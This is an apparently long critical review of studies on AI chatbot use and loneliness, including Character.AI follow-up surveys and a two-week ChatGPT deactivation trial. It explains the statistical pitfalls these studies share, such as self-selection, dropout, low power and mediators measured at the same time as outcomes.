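They also asked about major life events, such as moving house or a breakup, which could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. Hedrih reports that breakups tended to precede a drop in social connection but not a rise in social chatbot use. This makes Owen's situation a less likely explanation for the overall result. But few people go through a breakup in any four months, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. A list of major events also leaves out slower changes, such as a friendship that fades.

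Another limitation is that "social purposes" included asking for advice on life decisions as well as regular social conversations and companionship. These uses might have opposite effects. The Association for Psychological Science reports that in another experiment Dunn worked on, some people used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation they needed to have, while others used it for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. If Owen asks a chatbot how to make up with his brother, he may end up seeing his brother more, but the survey would count this together with evenings spent chatting for company.

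Only 979 people (46%) answered all four surveys, and another 466 answered three. Dropout could bias the result in either direction. Social use would look worse than it is if people who used a chatbot during a difficult period recovered and then lost interest in the study. If people who became very isolated stopped answering, the harm would look too small. Dropout also reduced the sample. If social use was as common among those who stayed as among everyone else, only about 250 to 300 of them reported it in any one survey.

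### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang and colleagues surveyed their sample of Character.AI users twice, about 12 months apart. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 no longer used chatbots, and the researchers counted their later use as zero. The study covered three aspects of use: intensity, companionship and self-disclosure.

People who used chatbots more intensely at the start later used them more for companionship (a slope of 0.32), even compared with others who started with the same main reason for use. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated conversations can lead to social use, whatever first brought people to the app. But the first survey let people choose only one main reason, so someone who came for the stories and also enjoyed the company would have counted as an entertainment user. Some of the companionship use that seemed to develop later may have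 been there from the start.

How intensely people used chatbots at the start had no clear direct link to their wellbeing a year later, after adjustment for their earlier wellbeing (slope −0.03, plausible range −0.13 to 0.06). The results for companionship and self-disclosure were similar. The direct estimate leaves out any harm that early use did by leading people to keep using chatbots, because the model also adjusts for use at follow-up.

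Zhang and colleagues estimated that part separately by multiplying two slopes. People who used chatbots more intensely at the start also tended to do so a year later (0.42), and more intense use at follow-up was associated with lower wellbeing then (−0.08). The product is an indirect link of about −0.03. The link was about −0.02 both for self-disclosure and for companionship as people described it in their own words. All three links were only just statistically significant, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.048. When the researchers instead identified companionship users by their main reason for using chatbots, the indirect link was not significant.

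Only the first of the two slopes relates an earlier measurement to a later one. The second relates use and wellbeing in the same survey, so it could arise because chatbots make people unhappy or because unhappy people turn to chatbots. Adjusting for wellbeing a year earlier doesn't rule out the possibility that a breakup or some other event during the year affected both chatbot use and wellbeing.

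The sum of the direct and indirect links is a better measure of whether earlier use predicts later wellbeing. For intensity of use, the sum is about −0.06, which is small and could easily be due to chance because the estimate of the direct link is so imprecise.

Zhang and colleagues tried to deal with the timing problem by simulating how much people had used chatbots between the surveys. They blended each person's first and second measurements in different proportions and added random noise. The association with wellbeing was always negative, but it was weaker when the first measurement had more weight. Blending two measurements can't show what people did in between. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they say that the simulation is no substitute for more frequent surveys.

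Zhang and colleagues also write that the links between chatbot use and wellbeing were "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". At follow-up, more intense users spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying these two figures gives an indirect link of −0.02 between more intense use and wellbeing.

Their figures don't support "mainly". After they accounted for in-person time, the remaining link between intensity and wellbeing was −0.06, so in-person time explained somewhat under a third of the original link. The remaining link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't mean it had disappeared. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, it was −0.11 and clearly significant.

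The claim has a more basic problem because the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey. Someone who has always spent little time with others would look the same as someone who stopped seeing friends after discovering Character.AI. The question also covered only the past week, so an illness or a busy week at work could have affected the answer.

The first survey measured loneliness and wellbeing, and the second measured chatbot use, so Zhang and colleagues have the data to test whether low wellbeing predicts later use. Their models leave out that path. Adding it would be an easy improvement and would make the study easier to compare with Folk and Dunn's.

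Dropout is an especially serious problem here because 63% of participants did not return. About 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. People who had used chatbots more intensely were less likely to return, and their odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity. People with higher wellbeing were also less likely to return, with odds about 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in wellbeing.

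The people who dropped out therefore include a disproportionate number of heavy users who had felt fine. The follow-up overstates the link between heavy use and low wellbeing if they continued to feel fine, and understates it if many of them later became unhappy. Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout by using each person's first answers and record on Prolific to estimate how likely they were to return, but this can't account for anything that happened to people during the year.

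Dropout also makes the averages misleading. Character.AI users' average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure includes all 1,182 participants and the second includes only the 439 who returned. Those who returned had been less happy from the start, so the gap between the averages overstates any decline in their life satisfaction.

### A year after a five-week experiment

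Suh and colleagues studied problematic use instead of wellbeing. Their participants had taken part in the 2024 experiment by Chandra and colleagues, in which 60 people used AI as they normally would, while 89 had to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. The second group used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional conversations, such as talking through personal struggles or managing stress.

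A year later, 114 of the 149 answered another survey. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of eight outcomes, including problematic use, dependence on AI, social connectedness and loneliness. The researchers had decided who would have the emotional conversations, so self-selection is less of a problem here than in the other year-long comparisons.

The result is mildly reassuring about the lasting effects of five weeks of such conversations. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the follow-up could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation. The group that had the emotional conversations was lonelier by 0.43 standard deviations, a difference that was significant before correction for the eight tests (p = 0.024) but not after. The comparison also didn't adjust for how lonely each group had been before the experiment.

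Suh and colleagues then combined the groups and asked what predicted problematic use. The conclusions they can draw depend on when they measured each variable.

| Measure | June 2024 (before the experiment) | August 2024 (after it) | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives for using AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frequency of use | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a different scale |
| Loneliness | Yes | No | Yes |
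| Emotional use | No | No | Yes |
| Problematic use | No | No | Yes |

All four motives in August 2024 predicted problematic use a year later. An increase of one standard deviation in the social motive was associated with a problematic-use score 0.33 points higher on the five-point scale, compared with 0.31 for escape, 0.29 for entertainment and 0.20 for the instrumental motive. Motives measured before the experiment gave similar results, so the five weeks of assigned conversations don't seem to explain the pattern.

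The differences between the motives were not statistically significant, and Suh and colleagues conclude that in their data the strength of people's motivation mattered more than its type. But 114 people are too few to show that the four motives are equally risky. Many answers were also at the ends of the scale, with 52% of people giving the lowest possible score for escape motives and 38% the highest for instrumental motives. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that only social and escape motives predicted later dependence among Chinese adolescents.

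The main claim of the paper is that motives lead to problematic use through what people do with AI more than through how often they use it. When the researchers added emotional use to the model, it accounted for 52% of the link between the escape motive and problematic use, 57% for entertainment, 77% for social and 94% for instrumental. Frequency of use accounted for only 17 to 39%. (They tested emotional use and frequency in separate models, so the shares can overlap.)

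If this is right, Ruth's practical reasons for using ChatGPT don't protect her if she also starts to use it emotionally. Suh and colleagues describe the risk as a "drift" towards emotional use. But they did not measure emotional use in 2024, so they can't tell whether people drifted or had been using AI that way all along. They say that finding out would require repeated measurements.

Emotional use and problematic use were also measured in the same survey, and the two measures overlap because the problematic-use scale includes the item on relieving helplessness or anxiety. When the researchers removed that item from the outcome, the indirect links through emotional use hardly changed, ranging from 0.22 to 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.24 to 0.37. The shared wording therefore explains little of the result. It remains unknown whether emotional use leads to problematic use or the reverse,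 since a person who can't stop using a chatbot may well begin to bring it their worries.

Suh and colleagues' study is weak evidence that purpose matters more than time spent. They measured frequency by how often each person used their main platform, and the top answer was "multiple times per day". Someone who asks three quick questions a day would get the same score as someone who chats for five hours. People also rated emotional use and problematic use on the same agreement scale, so a general tendency to agree with statements would strengthen the link between those two but not the link with frequency.

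The researchers also lacked an earlier measure of problematic use, so they could not rule out that people with strong motives in 2024 already had trouble controlling their use. In that case, their motives would not have been an early warning. The researchers measured dependence on AI in all three surveys, and adjusting for dependence in August 2024 would have brought them closer to showing whether strong motives lead to problematic use or the reverse.

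Loneliness in June 2024 had almost no correlation with problematic use a year later (0.03), but loneliness in August 2025 was correlated with it (0.29). This doesn't fit the idea that lonely people are more likely to develop problematic use, but the sample is so small that the true value of the first correlation could be as high as 0.2.

Problematic use was also rare. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. Most of the variation was therefore between people with no problem and people with a slight one.

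The study kept 77% of its participants, a far higher share than the other two studies. Those who left were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition at the start, compared with 47% of those who stayed. Suh and colleagues therefore call their estimates conservative. That is plausible for the overall level of problematic use, but the link between motives and problematic use could be stronger or weaker among those who left.

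### Comparing the surveys

In all three studies, people who used chatbots more, or in more social or emotional ways, tended to be doing worse or to have less control over their use. The studies differ in how well they show whether the chatbot use or the problems came first.

| Study | Adjusted for earlier level of the outcome? | Tested the reverse direction? | Participants who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
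| Folk and Dunn | Yes | Yes | 46% answered all four surveys |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | 37% |
| Suh and colleagues | No | No | 77% |

The study by Folk and Dunn provides the best evidence on whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or chatbot use leads to loneliness, and its support for the first is more consistent. The Character.AI follow-up is compatible with a small harmful effect of earlier use, but its clearest associations are between things measured at the same time. The study by Suh and colleagues has the same weakness, and it can't show whether anyone's use became more problematic during the year.

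*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) reports a shorter survey, which questioned 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third than students who had started out similarly. This association appeared only among students who already had good support from family and friends. But feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more anxiety about social situations in the next survey, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness.

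This doesn't necessarily contradict Folk and Dunn. Hu measured how supported students felt, not how much they used chatbots, and people who spend the same amount of time with a chatbot can feel very differently about it. The students were also younger than Folk and Dunn's participants, who were 40 on average. Chatbots may help people who have friends more than those who don't, even though the second group needs more help.

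None of these surveys gives a clear answer about Ruth and Owen. Folk and Dunn did not separate advice from companionship. In the Character.AI follow-up, intensity (−0.08), self-disclosure (−0.07) and companionship (−0.06) had about the same association with wellbeing, so seeking company did not appear worse than heavy use in general. However, the intensity scale partly measures attachment to chatbots.

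A better survey would ask the same people every month how much they use chatbots for work, for advice and for company, how much time they spend with friends, and how lonely they feel. Researchers could then test whether using chatbots for company in March predicts less time with friends in April, and whether that in turn predicts more loneliness in May. They should also test whether people see less of their friends first and then turn to a chatbot.

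## What happened when ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks

Most research on chatbots and loneliness concerns people who use them for company or emotional support. Researchers usually treat instrumental use, such as drafting a report with ChatGPT, as a harmless comparison, but it could also help or harm people's social lives. Someone might finish work early and meet a friend, or might lose the short conversations they used to have when they asked colleagues for help.

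In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues published an experiment testing which of these effects is larger. Lead researcher Dora Zhao, who had already worked on studies of AI companionship, said that the effect of "more mundane tasks" on wellbeing "was still not settled" (Dolan, 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*).

### Two weeks or one day without AI

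Participants had to live in the United States, use ChatGPT as their main AI assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, and have started using it at least a month earlier. They also had to use Chrome as their main browser and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of the 7,900 people Zhao and colleagues screened, 1,250 met the criteria, and 625 joined the trial between May and June 2026. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the chats the researchers collected.

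The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked people's ChatGPT accounts for new messages, to detect use on a phone. The researchers relied on people to report any use of other assistants on a phone.

Participants answered a survey at the start and four more during the trial, plus 11 short daily ones about their mood, work and social contact. Two weeks after the break ended, the researchers surveyed them again.

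### More contact and slightly less loneliness

The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Social interactions per day (daily surveys) | +0.15 | 0.007 |
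| Time spent socializing (daily surveys) | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working (daily surveys) | −0.05 | 0.576 |

The drop in loneliness was about as large as the improvement in wellbeing when people left Facebook for four weeks in 2018. The estimate is imprecise, because the p-value implies a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.19. Mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

Zhao and colleagues write in their summary that the break significantly increased the time people spent socializing. The average difference in that time between the groups over the two weeks was not significant, but the gap widened significantly, by about 0.02 standard deviations a day, and the gap in the number of interactions widened too. That makes sense if people need a few days to get used to asking somebody else, or to arrange to see them.

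Working time barely changed, so people don't seem to have socialized more by working less. But The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* notes that the trial did not establish whether people got as much done or kept up the quality of their work. A smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to doubt that they did. It had ten South Korean students and workers give up chatbots for four days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study was over, and others settled for lower-quality writing.

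Two weeks after the break, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. The plausible range is about 0.03 to 0.30, so this isn't evidence that the effect had grown. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure, although the groups had not differed significantly on either at the end of the break.

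The effect lasted, which is a little surprising. If people were less lonely because they had to ask colleagues instead of ChatGPT, they should have become lonelier again once ChatGPT was back. They may have kept asking colleagues, or kept using AI less. At follow-up, the two-week group reported spending less time with AI than the one-day group (by 0.43 standard deviations), but ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The records are too imprecise to tell whether the two-week group kept using AI less, and the follow-up survey had no questions about social contact.

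### Long-standing users and heavy users

The break reduced loneliness more in people who had used ChatGPT for longer. Each standard deviation of account length appears to have added 0.11 to the reduction, which would mean people with fairly new accounts saw almost no reduction in loneliness. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years, so stopping changes those routines more. But people who signed up early may differ from those who joined later in other ways, such as the kind of job they have.

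How much time people spent with AI each day made no detectable difference. This is harder to reconcile with displacement, because someone who uses ChatGPT for three hours a day should regain more conversations by giving it up than someone who uses it for 15 minutes. Minutes may be a poor measure of what ChatGPT replaces, since a two-minute question might replace a chat with a colleague, while two hours of programming with ChatGPT might replace programming alone.

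### Asking a chatbot instead of a colleague

Zhao and colleagues propose that AI assistants displace social contact by giving help that people would otherwise have asked other people for. If Ruth asks a colleague how to word an awkward paragraph, she may also hear about his holiday and end up going to lunch with him, whereas ChatGPT would only help her with the paragraph. This can happen even if she doesn't want company from a chatbot or spend much time with one.

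The researchers looked for evidence of this with a mediation analysis. As Zhang and colleagues did for Character.AI users, they multiplied an estimate of how the break changed people's social lives after one week by an estimate of how those changes were related to loneliness at the end. The indirect effect was −0.025 through time spent socializing and −0.054 through satisfaction with social contact. These are about a quarter and about half of the overall drop of 0.10, but they can overlap because they come from separate models.

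Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of only the first of the two estimates. The researchers did not assign anyone to socialize more, so people who went out more in the first week might have become less lonely for some other reason. Satisfaction with one's social contact is also close to the opposite of loneliness, so one would expect it to predict lower loneliness. Neither measure shows whether people had asked anyone for help.

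At the end of the break, the researchers asked the two-week group to describe in their own words how their social interactions had changed, then used software to sort the answers by theme.

| Theme | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Little or no change | 42.3% |
| Improved social interactions | 41.5% |
| Sought more interaction with others | 18.8% |
| More free time or fewer distractions | 9.2% |
| Worse or mixed social interactions | 8.8% |
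| More present or genuine in conversations | 8.5% |
| Turned to people for help or contact they would have sought from AI | 7.7% |

The last theme is the proposed mechanism, and includes people who asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. But only 7.7%, or about 20 people, mentioned it. If they alone accounted for the average drop in loneliness, each would have had to improve by about 1.3 standard deviations, an implausibly large change. Others may have asked people for help without thinking to mention it. Still, two of the other themes, free time and being more present, could just as easily follow from giving up a game or a news app.

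No one appears to have published a reply to the trial or repeated it, but other researchers have studied whether AI makes people less likely to ask for help. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, showed 248 American office workers descriptions of tasks they had supposedly done with or without AI, then asked how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. The average rating was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale for tasks described as done with AI.

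The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41) and smaller for checking work (0.26). For looking up information, it was 0.12 and not significant, perhaps because people already avoid bothering colleagues with questions they can look up. Whether the AI did the task or only assisted made no significant difference. This suggests that a worker who uses AI thoughtfully may lose as much contact as one who hands over the work.

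Chow and colleagues found experimental support for the first step of the proposed mechanism, but they measured what people said they would do in an imaginary office. The result is also partly to be expected, since people who have already had good help have less reason to ask for more.

The diary study by Oh and colleagues shows why people might not go back to asking coworkers of their own accord. Participants had come to see asking others for help as imposing on them. One worried about looking like a "finger prince/princess", Korean slang for someone who asks others what they could easily look up. Without chatbots, some did turn to people, and two found them more helpful than chatbots. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers had chosen people who depended heavily on chatbots for practical tasks.

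The largest workplace trial provides less support for displacement. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) randomly gave half of 7,137 workers at 66 firms access to Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Over six months, access reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week but did not significantly change time spent in meetings. Workers might have had less contact with colleagues, or they might only have read the same messages faster.

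Dillon and colleagues used software records, which are more reliable than people's own reports but miss conversations in corridors. Copilot was also new, and a typical participant had only one close colleague with access to it. The result makes it unlikely that contact at work collapses quickly, but it doesn't rule out the loss of the small, informal exchanges that Zhao and colleagues describe.

### Other explanations for the drop in loneliness

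Unequal dropout is the most obvious threat to the trial. By the end of the break, 14% of the two-week group had left, compared with 26% of the one-day group, even though Zhao and colleagues had given the control group a one-day break partly to keep dropout equal. The two-week group had a much better reason to stay, because they could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the one-day group could earn only $5.71.

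If the bonus kept some people in the two-week group who would have left the other group, they would make up about 14% of those who finished the two-week break. Dropout could explain the whole decrease in loneliness only if these people improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than the rest of their group, which seems unlikely. But a difference of only about 0.1 standard deviations would be enough to make the result no longer statistically significant.

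The researchers' main model uses the answers people gave before they dropped out. This removes the bias from dropout if those answers, and the other information in the model, account for any difference between people who dropped out and people who stayed. As a check, the researchers gave more weight to people who resembled those who dropped out, and got results of similar size and direction. Neither method can correct for something the researchers didn't measure, such as a new relationship that made someone too busy to answer.

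Of the people in the two-week group who finished, 81% avoided AI for the whole period, as far as the researchers could tell. The main analysis still counts the rest as part of the group, which preserves the random assignment but probably makes the effect look slightly smaller. If those who used AI gained nothing, the effect on those who avoided it would be about 0.12.

Participants also knew how long they had to stop. Someone who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks and reports almost every day how many people they have met may guess what the researchers hope to find. The one-day break was meant to make this harder, since everybody gave up AI for a while. It is somewhat reassuring that mood and general wellbeing didn't clearly change, because people who wanted to please the researchers, or were glad of the $80, would probably have reported feeling better overall. But that argument doesn't work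 if they guessed that the trial was about social life in particular.

People might also feel better because they completed a challenge. The higher sense of competence at follow-up fits this explanation, but pride should have been strongest when the break ended, and there was no significant difference then. A stricter control group would be paid the same $80 to give up something else they liked, such as online games, for the same two weeks.

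Participants had to accept $40 a week to give up AI assistants, which limits whom the results apply to but may not exclude many ordinary users. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum. They estimated that half would accept about $11, far less than the roughly $170 a month that Zhao and colleagues offered. However, 12% turned down $500, and frequent users wanted more money than occasional users.

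That question was hypothetical, so people could say yes without giving anything up. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,895 people were willing to stop for $40 a week, but it is unclear whether they asked all 7,900. If they did, nearly two-thirds were unwilling. Those who were unwilling might benefit more from a break than those who were willing if AI has replaced more of their conversations, or less if they have nobody else to ask.

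The last concern is that the researchers changed their analysis. Before the trial, they publicly registered a plan to compare the groups at the end of the break, adjusting for how people were at the start. In the paper, they instead averaged over all the surveys during the break and also adjusted for demographic details such as age. This is reasonable, because more measurements make an estimate more precise. But when researchers can choose between models after seeing the data, they may settle on the one that gives a clearer result.

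The results were similar in size and direction in an analysis close to the original plan, and also without the demographic details, so the new model is unlikely to have created the effect. But the p-value was 0.028, so a similar estimate from another model could easily miss the threshold for significance. OpenAI paid for the participants' compensation through a research grant, but it had no role in the analysis, and the result does not favor its product.

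### Giving up every use at once

None of these problems clearly accounts for the result, so the trial is fair evidence that a break from AI assistants slightly reduces loneliness in people like these. It is weaker evidence that instrumental use made them lonelier, because participants gave up all kinds of use at once, and about four in five had used AI socially at some point. If a tenth of the group had relied on ChatGPT for company and each became less lonely by one standard deviation, average loneliness would fall by 0.10 standard deviations even if people like Ruth didn't change at all.

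That example is extreme, and it is unlikely to be the whole explanation because personal topics make up a small share of people's chats. A direct check would compare only the 126 people who said they had never used AI socially. Both groups included some of them, so the comparison would still benefit from random assignment. But judging by the precision of the full trial, a sample that small could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 or larger.

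A new trial could block some uses of chatbots and allow others. Software can already sort messages by topic fairly well, so an extension could stop one group from discussing personal matters with a chatbot and another from using it for work, while a third group carried on as usual. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two of these groups, the trial would need about 2,000 people in each, if its measurements were as precise as those of Zhao and colleagues.

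If instrumental use does reduce people's contact with others, it is a poor baseline for other studies. A survey that finds companionship users lonelier than people who use chatbots for work would measure only the difference between the two groups, not any loss they share.

The trial could also underestimate AI's effect on people's social lives, because everyone around the participants could still use it. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, a 2025 interview study of 17 computing students in North America, students said they felt isolated and missed solving problems with friends. Some who asked classmates for help got an answer copied from a chatbot, or a suggestion to ask one. Ruth may have the same experience if she gives up ChatGPT while her colleagues keep using it.

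## Statistical weaknesses the studies share

Most of the doubts about the surveys, logs and trials come from a few statistical problems. Small invented examples show how each problem works and how large an error it can cause.

### Self-selection

Imagine 1,000 chatbot users, 200 of whom are lonely. Suppose chatbots have no effect on anyone's loneliness, but 30% of the lonely users and 10% of the rest use one for company.

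| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for company | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Don't use them for company | 140 | 720 | 16% |

A survey would find loneliness far more common among companionship users even if chatbots helped. If the conversations ended the loneliness of 15 of the 60 lonely companionship users, 32% of companionship users would still be lonely, about twice the share among the others. The Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues has this weakness because it compared companionship users with everyone else at a single point in time.

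Real users do seem to sort themselves in this way. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) found that, among 766 people who shared their conversations, those with at least moderate symptoms of depression used ChatGPT more to discuss loneliness, relationships and mental health. That comparison can't show whether the symptoms or the usage came first, but some differences between users probably existed before they started using ChatGPT. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) reports that, among 168 users, those with high attachment anxiety (a tendency to worry that other people will leave or stop caring) were more dependent on ChatGPT and more emotionally engaged with it.

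Chat logs are a poor substitute for a questionnaire when researchers want to adjust for such differences. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues tried to identify people with more symptoms from their language. Given one person with more symptoms and one with fewer, their model would pick out the one with more symptoms 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Misclassified use

Random errors in classifying users usually make the difference between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users talk to chatbots for company, and they are on average 0.30 standard deviations lonelier than the rest. Software flags 90 of them, but also 90 of the other 900. Half of the flagged group therefore don't talk to chatbots for company, and the measured gap shrinks to about 0.15.

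Surveys can put users in the wrong group just as badly. Among the Character.AI users who chose something other than companionship as their main reason, 46.8% still described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "partner". If all of them were really companionship users, a true gap of 0.30 between the two kinds of user would be measured as 0.16.

Errors can also create a difference where none exists, if they are more common in one group than in another. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely, and a fifth of each group, 40 lonely people and 160 others, talk to chatbots for company. All 40 lonely people remember and report these conversations, but only 80 of the 160 others do. In the survey, 33% of companionship users would be lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else, although the true figure is 20% for both.

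Research on social media offers a possible example. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* studied 495 adolescents and found that estimates of their social media use over the past year were weakly correlated (0.05) with symptoms such as anxiety and low mood. Use recorded by their phones was not significantly correlated with these symptoms. The associations are so small that this difference could be due to chance.

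Several recent studies have compared the AI use people report with records of what they do. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes one in which 455 members of the public estimated how often they used AI, and their estimates correlated only moderately with their browsing history. But the history covered only Chrome and no phone apps, so some people may have correctly reported use that the researchers couldn't see.

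People may be worse at describing how they use chatbots than how much they use them. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 141,000 messages from 52 people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions. It sorted the messages into eight roles that a user can give a chatbot, such as making a decision or setting out the options. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they gave the chatbot most often, when random guessing would have got six or seven right. Participants tended to overestimate how often they asked for help thinking something through, and to underestimate how often they asked the chatbot to decide or judge for them.

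Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the software's labels, which agreed with those of human experts only a little over 70% of the time. People may also find it easier to remember whether their use was for companionship or instrumental than which of the eight roles applied. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any survey that asks people whether they vent or solve problems, or whether they rely on a chatbot passively.

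Brief, practical use may be the hardest kind to measure by survey. Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, concludes that surveys give a workable idea of how much people use ChatGPT but easily miss short exchanges. In an experiment reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 54% of people used AI to find another word for "enjoy", though almost nobody had said they would. The experiment tested people's predictions rather than their memory, but it suggests that people often use AI for small tasks without planning to. If Ruth loses contact with colleagues because she asks a chatbot a series of two-minute questions, a survey might miss almost all of that use.

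### Adjusting for time spent

Adjusting a trial's results for minutes of use can produce a false difference if the assigned condition affects how long people talk.

Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people to discuss personal topics with a chatbot and 100 to discuss topics of their choice, and neither kind of topic affects loneliness. In each group, 20 people score 3.0 for loneliness, 30 score 2.5 and 50 score 2.0. Lonelier people talk longer, and choosing the topic makes people talk longer. In the personal-topic group, only the 20 loneliest people talk for more than five minutes a day. In the free-choice group, the 30 who score 2.5 do too.

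| Daily use | Average loneliness, personal topics | Average loneliness, free choice |
|---|---|---|
| More than five minutes | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| Five minutes or less | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| Everyone | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Among people with similar daily use, those with personal topics look 0.2 or 0.3 points lonelier. Overall, the two groups are equally lonely, as expected.

The March 2025 analysis by Fang and colleagues ran this risk. Participants who could choose their topic talked for an average of 6.02 minutes a day, compared with 5.12 for personal topics and 4.92 for non-personal ones. Heavier users were also lonelier, so adjusting for minutes would have made the personal group look worse relative to the group that chose its topics. The researchers reported a difference in that direction, but the published figures don't show how much of it came from the adjustment.

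Researchers running a trial can leave minutes of use out of their analysis, as Fang and colleagues did in October, but there is no simple solution for surveys. If wanting company leads people to use chatbots more, and heavy use makes them lonelier, adjusting for minutes hides part of the harm. But if lonely people use chatbots more for every purpose, leaving minutes out makes the bias from self-selection worse.

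### Too few people to detect small effects

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the standard 5% significance threshold. To compare two groups of equal size, they need roughly this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the standardised effect, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because d is squared, detecting an effect a third as large requires nine times as many people.

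Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start reduces the number of participants a trial needs, because it removes differences between people that the trial didn't cause. If loneliness at the start and at the end have a correlation of r, a trial that would need n participants without the adjustment needs only n × (1 − r²).

| Effect | People per group, no adjustment | People per group, adjusted (r = 0.8) |
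|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,260 |

The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues had about 310 people per group and gained precision by surveying them repeatedly. Judging by its p-value, it had about a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10 on loneliness and a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.05.

Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. In that experiment, an estimate had to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant result would overstate it by more than three-quarters. The published estimate of 0.10 could still be accurate, but this risk is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

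Comparing the effects of different kinds of use requires even larger samples. Suppose giving up chatbots reduces loneliness by 0.125 standard deviations in people who mostly use them for company, and by 0.075 in people who mostly use them for work. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is 0.10 and the difference between the two effects is 0.05. Researchers who didn't adjust for starting loneliness would need about 3,100 people in total to detect the average effect, but about 50,000 to detect the difference.

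The sixteenfold increase has two causes. First, each of the two effects is estimated from only half the sample, which doubles its variance (the square of its typical error), and subtracting one effect from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people. Second, the difference here is only half that large, which multiplies the number by four again.

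Even with the precision that Zhao and colleagues achieved, researchers would need about 16,000 people. They would need about 25,000 if one group made up only a fifth of participants, as people who had never used AI socially did in the experiment. Unless a trial is that large, a finding of no significant difference between kinds of user is weak evidence that the kind of use doesn't matter.

If researchers randomly assigned the kind of use, they could detect a difference of 0.05 between two groups with about 12,600 people in total, a quarter of the 50,000. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would reduce that to about 4,500.

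### Mediators measured at the same time as outcomes

A mediator is a step through which one thing affects another. If chatbots make people lonelier by reducing the time they spend with friends, that time is the mediator. When researchers measure chatbot use, the mediator and wellbeing in one survey, multiplying the estimated strengths of the links between them can suggest a causal chain even if none exists.

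Suppose having a bad month, because of illness or trouble at work, correlates at 0.4 with more chatbot use, less time with friends and lower wellbeing, and none of those three affects the others. The standard calculation would still give a link of −0.16 between chatbot use and time with friends, and a link of 0.14 between time with friends and wellbeing after adjusting for chatbot use. Multiplying the two links gives about −0.02, which would appear to show that chatbots reduce wellbeing by keeping people away from their friends.

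Those figures are nearly identical to the −0.17, 0.14 and −0.02 that Zhang and colleagues reported for Character.AI users, whose in-person time they measured only in the second survey. A moderately strong common cause is enough to produce an association of this size. But the match doesn't show that bad months explain their result, partly because their analysis also adjusted for wellbeing a year earlier.

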